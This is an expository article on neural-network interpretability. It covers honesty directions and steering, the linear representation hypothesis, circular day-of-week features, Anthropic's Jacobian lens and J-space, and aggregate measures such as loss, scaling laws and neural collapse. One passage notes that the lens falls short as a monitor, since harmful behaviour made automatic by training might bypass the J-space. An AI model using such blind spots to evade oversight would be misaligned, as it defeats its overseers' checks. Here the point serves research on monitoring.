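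Proponents of representation engineering accept that someone could in principle derive a network's representations from its neurons, or a program from its machine code, but they doubt that this is a useful way to study either. Representation engineering, they write, is not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry". They also distrust bottom-up control, because changing one small mechanism in a complex system often has diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere.

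Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the proposal in his 2025 AI Frontiers essay, after his arguments about complexity. "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety," he writes. He suggests that developers could choose a safety objective, then assess and engineer the model's compliance directly in its representations. He reports that he and his colleagues have used the method to make models forget knowledge with dangerous uses, answer more honestly and resist adversarial attacks.

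Hendrycks compares describing representations by their geometry to meteorology, since forecasters do not trace every molecule in the air. The comparison makes representation engineering sound a little more developed than it is. Forecasters have equations that connect pressure, temperature and wind, but representation engineers have to find each direction by experiment and have no comparable equations for how a change along one direction will affect the others.

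### Networks that work with layers missing

Hendrycks's main evidence for working from the top down is that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Zou and colleagues cite such experiments on image networks (Veit et al., 2016) and language models (McGrath et al., 2023), and call the results incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

Much of this robustness arises because each layer adds its contribution to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 6. If any one layer is removed, the right answer still leads 9 to 6, even though each layer does an identifiable job.

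The experiments therefore refute the idea that a network is a chain of essential steps. The network could still contain circuits, because several circuits can do the same job. The experiments also don't show that directions are the right thing to study instead, because removing a layer tests whether the model can work without it and reveals little about how best to describe what remains.

Measures of overall behaviour can also miss the loss of a particular ability. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers removed up to ten directions per token across a band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but its accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell to near zero in the heaviest version of the test.

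### Finding a direction and using it

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Their average activations are (2, 1, 0) on honest text and (0, 1, 1) on dishonest text. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction for honesty:

v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1).

The middle neuron drops out because its average is the same for both kinds of text.

To read a new activation h, we compute the dot product h·v by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The honest average scores 4 and the dishonest average scores −1, so the midpoint is 1.5. An activation of (1, 1, 1) scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which is slightly on the dishonest side.

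To remove the direction, we subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h·v/|v|²)v = (1, 1, 1) − (1/5)(2, 0, −1) = (0.6, 1, 1.2).

The new activation scores 0, which is much closer to the dishonest average of −1 than to the honest average of 4. Removing an "honesty direction" can therefore make a model look less honest than before. To get a neutral score, halfway between the averages, we would have to add 0.1v to the original activation instead.

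To steer towards honesty, we add v at a chosen strength α:

h + αv = (1, 1, 1) + α(2, 0, −1).

A strength of 0.5 gives (2, 1, 0.5), which scores 3.5, close to the honest average. A strength of 2 gives (5, 1, −1), which scores 11, far beyond either average. The later layers may never have received anything like it in training, so we can't assume they will process it as extreme honesty.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the work into reading, which locates a representation, and control, which uses it to steer the model. For reading, Zou and colleagues start with texts that bring out the property they want to locate. To find a concept, they ask the model how much of it a passage contains and record the activations at the last token before the answer. For honesty, they pair an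 instruction to be honest with an instruction to be dishonest and follow both with the same text. They then subtract the activations within each pair and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

With so few examples, the direction can pick up something else that the texts share. If the honest texts were all short, the direction would partly measure length. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their samples gave much worse results for similar reasons. Astral Codex Ten adds that a concept may have several directions, such as separate ones for cats as animals, pets and metaphors, and that researchers may have sampled only one.

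Adding a fixed direction also shifts the activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues got stronger control by running each input with both an honest and a dishonest prompt and using the difference between the two activations. This requires extra computation every time the model runs, so they also trained a small set of additional weights to produce a similar change.

Zou and colleagues' best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama 2 chat models got about 32% of the questions right when their answer was taken to be the one they assigned the highest probability, and 57–61% when it was taken to be the one that scored highest along a truthfulness direction. They attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, but it may only show that the activations contain information that the model does not use when it assigns probabilities to the answers.

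### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the traditional form of this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each feature lies along a line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few of these features, each multiplied by its strength.

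The earliest evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs learn to represent words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers have since found directions in language models for latitude, longitude and year of birth, and directions for the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also cites Marks and Tegmark's "truth direction", which separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics.

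It is possible to state the hypothesis more strictly. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from Park and colleagues in which a direction v represents a concept only if adding it makes the concept more probable in the output:

Pr(concept | h + αv) > Pr(concept | h), for positive α.

This asks more of a direction than that it separate two sets of texts, because it must also affect what the model writes.

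Geometric claims need some care because a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its vectors. In the last step, a language model takes the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for each possible token. If we doubled the first number in every context vector and halved it in every token vector, all the predictions would stay the same. But the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Anyone who claims that two concepts are at right angles therefore has to say how they measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

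A network can store features as directions even if measuring along those directions doesn't reliably detect them. In the earlier example of superposition, the activations for "dog" and "heart" together were an exact sum of two arrows, but measuring along each arrow wrongly detected "apple" instead. A more complicated rule could avoid this mistake if concepts are always either fully present or absent, because "apple" alone gives a reading of 1 and the false "apple" gives 0.62. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats storing features as directions and reading them that way as separate assumptions, and proves that even if both hold, the number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. So the hypothesis does not limit a model to a few simple concepts.

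### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, fit on a circle better than on a line. On a circle, each day is next to the days before and after it. A line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, moving forward one day is a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees. Moving forward two days from Saturday is a turn of about 103 degrees, past Sunday to Monday.

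Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They used sparse autoencoders, which tend to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions. They grouped similar features, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes these formed. Days of the week and months formed circles in calendar order in both models, and years of the twentieth century did so in GPT-2.

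A circle on a graph could be two one-dimensional features plotted together. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" therefore calls a multidimensional feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are independent or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, and breeds of dog rarely occur together, so both are reducible. The coordinates of a circle are not independent, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical ones.

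Engels and colleagues then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the activations within the circle changed the answers, which is evidence that the models use the circle for this arithmetic. The result contradicts only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a flat space of few dimensions, and they keep the idea that activations are sums of features.

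Researchers disagree about whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that words for earlier or later times of day shift the activation towards the previous or next day, as if positions between the days represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models and found something closer to seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

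Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount to clock times. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it off the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two. Activations from tens of thousands of web page excerpts formed seven clusters with largely empty gaps between them.

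Seven states in a ring are enough for calendar arithmetic, so these results don't overturn the main finding about circles. But they do limit how people can use it. Someone who steers a model halfway from Monday to Tuesday should not expect to get Monday evening, because the shape of a smooth curve through seven points is partly the choice of the person drawing it.

### Counting characters on a curve

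Some documents start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To continue such a document, a language model has to track how many characters are in the current line, even though it receives text as tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" found that a language model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. A curve can keep 41 close to 42 and far from 60 without needing ever-larger activations for larger numbers. Each feature is active along a particular stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain is active when the animal is in a particular location.

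The model builds the count from token lengths. Attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. If the line has room for six more characters and the next word has seven, the word needs a new line. If the remaining room and the word's length lie along perpendicular axes, one straight boundary separates the cases that need a new line from those that do not.

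The researchers supported this account by changing the activations. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the model's count. They use features and attention heads as well as curves, and argue for combining geometry with mechanistic work.

A fitted curve may be only part of how a model counts. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a model's character counts, then removed the dimensions containing the helix from one layer. This did little harm at normal line widths and increased errors only on wider lines. Over the full range from 20 to 300 characters, the helix fitted the model's activations poorly, with an R² of 0.18, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model may have another way to count at normal widths, or the helix may poorly describe the one it uses.

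### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have to decide to look for honesty before they can find an honesty direction. The Jacobian lens, which the Anthropic researchers introduced in their July 2026 paper, instead gives one direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Each direction shows how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table that records how a small change in each number of one list affects each number of another. Here the first list is the activation at some layer, and the second is the activation at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. If slightly raising a number in the first list raises a number in the second by five times as much in one prompt and by the same amount in another, the average is 3. The researchers average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates the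 model's general tendency to put a concept into words from how it uses the concept in a particular sentence.

They then apply the average table J to an activation h:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

J converts the activation into its expected effect on the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W_U is the table the model already uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list of words. An older method, the logit lens, omits J. It assumes that every layer represents things as the final layer does, so it is less reliable in earlier layers.

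When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, although the model wrote only the final answer.

### The spider and the ant

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was among the top lens readings in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the model answered "6".

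In a simplified version with three neurons, "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is the direction (0, 1, 0). Swapping the two turns an activation of (5, 1, 3) into (1, 5, 3). The third number, which stands for everything else the model represents, does not change. Real lens directions are not at right angles, so the researchers first calculate how much of each the activation contains.

They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, they also tried swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used that step to work out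 the answer.

They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions. At any moment about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. On another set of two-step questions, the researchers found the direction for each middle step by a different method, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space. So the patterns that matter most to reasoning may account for little of the variation, and a method that looks only for large patterns could miss them.

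According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and then a question about it, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The character count a model uses to place line breaks also bypasses the J-space unless someone asks the model to report it.

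The researchers state several further limits:

- Each direction corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly at all.
- The lens gives a list of concepts without the relations between them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify which belongs to which.
- Some readings make no sense to people, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to detect it.
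- The researchers do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict in advance which tasks will depend on it.

For these reasons, they do not think the lens is enough for monitoring a model. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps check the method but not the success rates.

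### The mechanistic objection

In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, distinguishes what information a network contains from what it uses that information for. The mechanistic objection to representation engineering is that a direction shows only what information the network contains. Astral Codex Ten points out that a direction for cats teaches people very little about how a model would answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine.

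The three-neuron example shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose the next layer has one neuron that reads only the middle number, with weights (0, 1, 0). The honesty direction (2, 0, −1) has a zero in that place, so adding any amount of it has no effect on that neuron. If the weights were (1, 0, 0) instead, adding the direction at a strength of 0.5 would raise the neuron's input by 1. The activations, and so the direction, are the same in both networks, and only the weights determine whether the network uses the direction. This also happens in large models. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle for the calculation.

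Zou and colleagues anticipate this objection, accepting that reading a direction establishes only a correlation, and they list three stronger kinds of experiment. Researchers can increase or suppress the direction and see whether behaviour changes, remove it and measure what the model can no longer do, or remove it and then restore it to see whether the ability returns. The spider swap is the first kind. It shows that the model uses the concept, even though no one has traced the weights that connect "spider" to "8", just as doctors established that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how.

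This is a good reply to the claim that directions reveal nothing about use, but a weaker reply to the claim that they do not explain how the model computes. A successful swap shows that a cause produces an effect, but not the steps between them. Those steps matter when the effect fails to appear, as it did in 30% of the trials on the two larger models.

Researchers can often use geometry to predict which swaps will fail, without knowing the circuit. In a broader test, the researchers applied the same swaps to questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 of 192 gave the intended answer. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, which researchers can measure before they change anything. Swaps worked most reliably for country names, which were strongly present, and poorly for the weakly present number words. The model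 may handle small numbers automatically, as it does line breaks, or it may reason with them in a form that does not line up with the lens directions for number words. To find out which, researchers would have to trace how the model computes with them.

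## Whether aggregate quantities show what a network has learned

Aggregate laws would make that kind of tracing unnecessary for some purposes, and the case for them leans on a comparison with gases. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, the volume V, the temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant) and ignores where any single molecule is. If someone halves the volume at a constant temperature, the pressure doubles. Physicists derive the law for infinitely many particles, as Simon and colleagues note, and it still describes real parcels of gas accurately.

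### How far the comparison with gases holds

Lillicrap and Kording objected that atoms are interchangeable and keep no trace of their past, while neither may be true of brain cells. Artificial neurons are interchangeable in one sense. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. The output depends on which neurons the layer contains, not on their order, so theorists can describe a very wide layer by a probability distribution.

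How much the distribution has to contain depends on the network's initial weights. Simon and colleagues describe a "lazy" regime, in which each weight hardly moves during training, but many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. Theorists can solve this case exactly, but the network's internal representations stay almost as they were at random initialisation, so it learns no new features. In the "rich" regime, which requires the last layer to start with smaller weights, the weights move a lot and groups of neurons specialise in different properties of the data. The description then has to include those groups, so the comparison with gases works best for networks that learn the fewest features.

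Trained weights also contain information about their starting values. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, can compute uvx from an input x. If training moves the weights in very small steps, u² − v² never changes. When trained to double its input, the network ends at u = 2 and v = 1 if it starts from u = 1.73 and v = 0, but at u = 1 and v = 2 if it starts from u = 0 and v = 1.73. Both trained networks compute 2x, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell where each one began. Simon and colleagues report that similar conserved quantities exist in much larger networks, though training with random batches of examples slowly erodes them.

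Supporters of aggregate laws can reply that these individual histories often make little difference to the result. Two image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Two rival designs for image recognition also perform about equally well once researchers match their computation, data and training recipes. This universality is one reason Simon and colleagues expect a simple common explanation.

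This is good evidence that the details of the architecture matter less than people once thought, but weaker evidence that anyone can summarise what the networks learned. Networks can learn nearly the same things and still learn too much to summarise, just as two accurate encyclopedias can agree on almost everything and both be long.

### When a summary is enough

It helps to state exactly what a summary must do. Let w be the full state of a system, S(w) a summary of it, F(w) its state after the next step, and Y the quantity that people want to predict. The summary is sufficient for Y if

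S(w) = S(w′) implies Y(F(w)) = Y(F(w′)).

In other words, all detailed states with the same summary lead to the same future value of the target.

A gas very nearly meets this condition. If every molecule were flying towards the left wall, the gas would have the same volume and energy as usual but would press on only one side of its container. Physicists can ignore such arrangements because they almost never occur. People who study networks can't as easily assume that unusual cases are rare, because training drives the weights towards unusual arrangements and some users deliberately look for unusual inputs.

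Average loss fails the condition even in the two-weight example from the edge of stability, where the loss is ½yx², y is the curvature in the direction of x, and the learning rate is 0.01:

| | x | y | Loss now | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

The two networks have the same loss, but one training step reduces the first network's loss to zero and multiplies the second's by nine. The loss alone is therefore not enough to predict every later loss, but the loss and y together are, because x² can be calculated from them. Nobody has a comparable proof for a real network, so people have to find out by experiment which summaries come close to being sufficient.

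Predicting how a system behaves on its own is also easier than predicting how it responds to interference. A barometer reading helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle up will not prevent one. Causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed, adds the stricter requirement that a simple model also predict the effects of interference. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system if changing the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model.

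Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. In the second run the first sum is 9, and the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold it into the first run. If the explanation is right, the output changes from 6 to 12. The activations for 1 + 2 and for 0 + 3 should also be interchangeable, since both stand for 3. This is the sufficiency condition again, with the researcher's intervention as the next step.

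Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit a network. This is less of a worry for aggregate quantities. Everyone computes average loss the same way, for example, so nobody can adjust its definition until it fits. But a fixed summary may be insufficient for the target people care about, and no adjustment can fix this.

### What an average hides

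Suppose a model's loss is 2 on every case, and a fault raises it to 10 on one case in 10,000. On those cases, the probability the model assigns to the right token drops from about 14% to about 0.005%, but the average loss over all cases rises by only 0.0008.

This change would be hard to notice. If the losses on individual cases have a standard deviation of 2, an average over a million cases has a typical random error of 0.002, more than twice the change. If the loss on all the other cases falls by 0.001 at the same time, the average even improves by about 0.0002, although the model fails completely on the faulty case.

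Engineers can avoid the problem by measuring loss separately on the kind of case that worries them, once they know what that kind is. An average is much better at revealing faults that affect most of a network at once. Lillicrap and Kording describe how engineers plot histograms of activations and gradients to see whether learning is slowing down or stopping for some trivial reason, and then adjust the learning rate accordingly. The histograms therefore help engineers control training, but, as Lillicrap and Kording add, they do not explain what the network computes.

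### Loss and abilities

Developers want low loss mainly because they expect models with lower loss to be more capable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study of language models to see whether performance improved predictably as loss fell. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, followed no trend, or was too noisy to use.

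The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the results. The researchers compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured the same models' loss on computer code. A model trained on little code has a high loss on code, so matching models by code loss probably pairs it with one that is weaker in other respects.

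Trends also changed between experiments. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This suggests that the 39% figure partly reflects how people run these experiments. Lourie and colleagues reused data from only two projects, and they accept that better techniques might overcome the difficulties.

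Apple researchers replied later that year with a more optimistic result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the amount of training computation. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is computation, and A and α are constants that they fit separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that random guessing counts as zero. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times as much computation raises Q to about 65%, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 76%.

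The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average relative error was 2.0%. Methods that first predicted a loss-like measure and then converted it to accuracy had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, which the researchers attributed to errors in the first stage growing in the second. In another comparison in the same paper, the formula's average error over twelve tests was higher, at 4.7%, with errors of about 10% on school mathematics and 13% on one programming test.

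Krajewski and colleagues asked an easier question, so their results do not refute the 39% figure. They kept the architecture and the mixture of data fixed, used well-known tests, and left out results less than five percentage points above guessing. When they trained models on C4 alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so there was no improvement to predict. They state most of these conditions themselves. They also cite OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's average score on programming problems, from models that used a thousandth of the computation, and note that performance on individual problems could still get worse as models grew.

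The choice of data explains much of the disagreement. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. The training data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this finding by assuming that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when nobody can say in advance what those abilities will be. In terms of the sufficiency condition, loss may be enough to predict ability if the summary also includes the training data.

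Two models can have the same average loss but opposite strengths. Suppose two models are tested on equal amounts of code and prose. One has a loss of 1.5 on code and 2.5 on prose, and the other has 2.5 on code and 1.5 on prose. Both average 2, but a programmer would want only the first. The programmer could not tell them apart from average loss, though a record of the training data might help. Loss by itself is therefore useful for diagnosis, but developers make changes through the training data. A developer who adds mathematics to it can improve a model's mathematical ability while its average loss on web pages hardly changes.

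### Flatness and stages of learning

Average loss may also fall smoothly while a network reorganises internally. Some researchers look for such changes in the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. Simon and colleagues trace this work to Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, and say it aims to explain training as a sequence of phase transitions, a little like water freezing.

The main measure is the local learning coefficient, written λ. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

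V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the surface is flatter. With one weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable values lie within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, they lie within ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide.

An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has a coefficient of d/2, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The coefficient can therefore be read as half the number of weights that affect the loss. Sharpness measures only the steepest direction, so two networks can have the same sharpness and very different coefficients.

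Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. In 2023 Lau and colleagues proposed estimating λ by letting the weights wander. Starting from the trained weights w*, a program takes small random steps, with a pull towards lower loss and a pull back towards w*, and records the average loss along the way. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*),

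where n is the number of training examples. If the surface is flat, the weights can wander far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 724. The result depends on the step size and on the strength of the pull, so a change in the estimate during training is more trustworthy than its absolute value.

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to a small two-layer transformer. They divided its training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then used other measurements to see what the model was learning in each stage. It first learned which tokens commonly follow one another, then longer common phrases. After that it developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and finally heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

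The match is encouraging because the coefficient contains no information about tokens or phrases, and the researchers confirmed the stages by other means. But the coefficient may sometimes change without a new ability appearing, and a rare skill that involves few weights could appear without visibly changing it, much as the rare failure was hidden in the average loss. The transformer was also tiny by current standards.

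For now, the coefficient is a diagnostic tool that researchers can use to decide which saved copies of a network to examine. They need other methods to find out what changed. They also can't change the coefficient on its own, since adjusting the learning rate or the data to move it would alter many other things too.

### Judging a network from its weights alone

Someone who downloads a trained network may have no test data for it. In 2021 Martin, Peng and Mahoney argued that a good deal about the network's quality can still be learned from its weights. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, which stretches its inputs strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The list of these strengths is the matrix's spectrum. For a matrix of random numbers of similar size, the strengths stay within a fairly narrow band. In many trained networks, a few are far larger, and the number of strengths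 of size s falls off as a power law, s^(−α).

Such a distribution has a heavy tail. Strengths above ten times a given level are about 100 times rarer than strengths above that level when the exponent α is 3, and about 10,000 times rarer when it is 5. Martin and Mahoney interpret a smaller exponent, within limits, as a sign that the layer has learned more structure from its data. Across hundreds of published networks, measures based on these exponents tracked the networks' reported quality without using any test examples.

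Such a correlation can easily mislead, as Martin and Mahoney showed in later work on networks from a contest to predict accuracy on new data. They found a Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups changes a trend. Measures based on the exponent worked well among networks with the same number of layers but could work poorly across networks of different depths. Measures based on the overall size of the weights worked well across depths but could work poorly among networks of the same depth. Someone choosing between two downloaded networks would need to know which comparison applies, and cannot learn that from the spectrum alone.

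Weight spectra can help people choose training settings as well as diagnose a network. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues used the spectra's exponents during training to choose a separate learning rate for each layer, with higher rates for layers that seemed to have learned less. The method aims to improve general accuracy, and neither the exponents nor the learning rates show which facts a layer holds.

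### Neural collapse

Networks that sort inputs into classes develop an unusually exact regularity in their last hidden layer. Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that, late in training, the activations for each class gather tightly around their average, and the averages spread out into a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. For three classes, this is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between the arrows from the centre to its corners. For ten classes, every pair of arrows is about 96 degrees apart. Researchers call this neural collapse because the variation within each class almost disappears.

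Simon and colleagues describe later theory that explains the arrangement as the lowest-energy one when the network is trained with the standard classification loss and a little weight decay, which penalises large weights. The separation of classes also improves from layer to layer, often at a regular rate. In a related pattern, each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of error in predicting the next token by about the same factor. If each of 24 layers removed 10% of the remaining error, 8% would be left.

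Neural collapse shows what the output end of a well-trained classifier looks like, but gives very little information about how the network got there. In the ideal arrangement, "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "lorry". The explanation depends only on the loss and the weight decay, not on the content of the pictures. A network that has memorised random labels should therefore collapse in the same way as one that has learned to recognise animals, although the two can behave completely differently on new pictures.

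Zhu and colleagues (2021) nonetheless used this result to make training more efficient. Because theory predicts the last layer's final arrangement, they fixed the layer in that arrangement from the start and trained only the rest of the network. This cut memory use by more than 20% in one image network with no loss of accuracy. The method gives engineers some control over the memory training requires, but it doesn't show what the earlier layers learn.

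Another regularity shows more of what a network has learned. In many trained networks, the first layer's weights line up with the average sensitivity of the output to each input, a relation that Simon and colleagues call the neural feature ansatz. If a network predicts house prices from size and door colour, and changing the colour never changes the prediction, its first layer should give door colour almost no weight. A person can therefore tell from the weights which inputs the network uses on average, but not how it combines them. An input that matters for only one house in 10,000 would barely show up in the weights.

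### Similarity between networks

The reply from universality would be stronger if different networks represented the world in the same way. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the networks converge to, and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

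One family of measures compares the whole pattern of relations among a set of inputs. The most popular is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Another family compares each input's nearest neighbours. For example, researchers give a vision model 1,024 images and a language model the matching captions, find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many are the same. If four of the ten are the same, the score is 0.4.

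Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can raise many of these scores. Wide networks produce many activations per input, and when there are few inputs by comparison, even unrelated networks get a CKA score well above zero. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and comparing more pairs gives a higher maximum by chance. Width distorts neighbour overlap much less. For unrelated networks, the overlap averages 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

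Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose that two small networks score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The raw score doubles, but the corrected score falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

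The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more similar in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

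Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a maximum over layers depends on properties of each model. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the corrected trend with model size kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

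More generally, they argue that some measures are stricter than others. If two networks agree on all distances, they must agree on every item's neighbours, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a cat is 1 unit from a dog and 2 from a horse in one network, and 1 and 10 units away in another. The dog is the cat's nearest neighbour in both, although the distance to the horse differs greatly. Two networks can therefore match on one measure and differ on another without contradiction.

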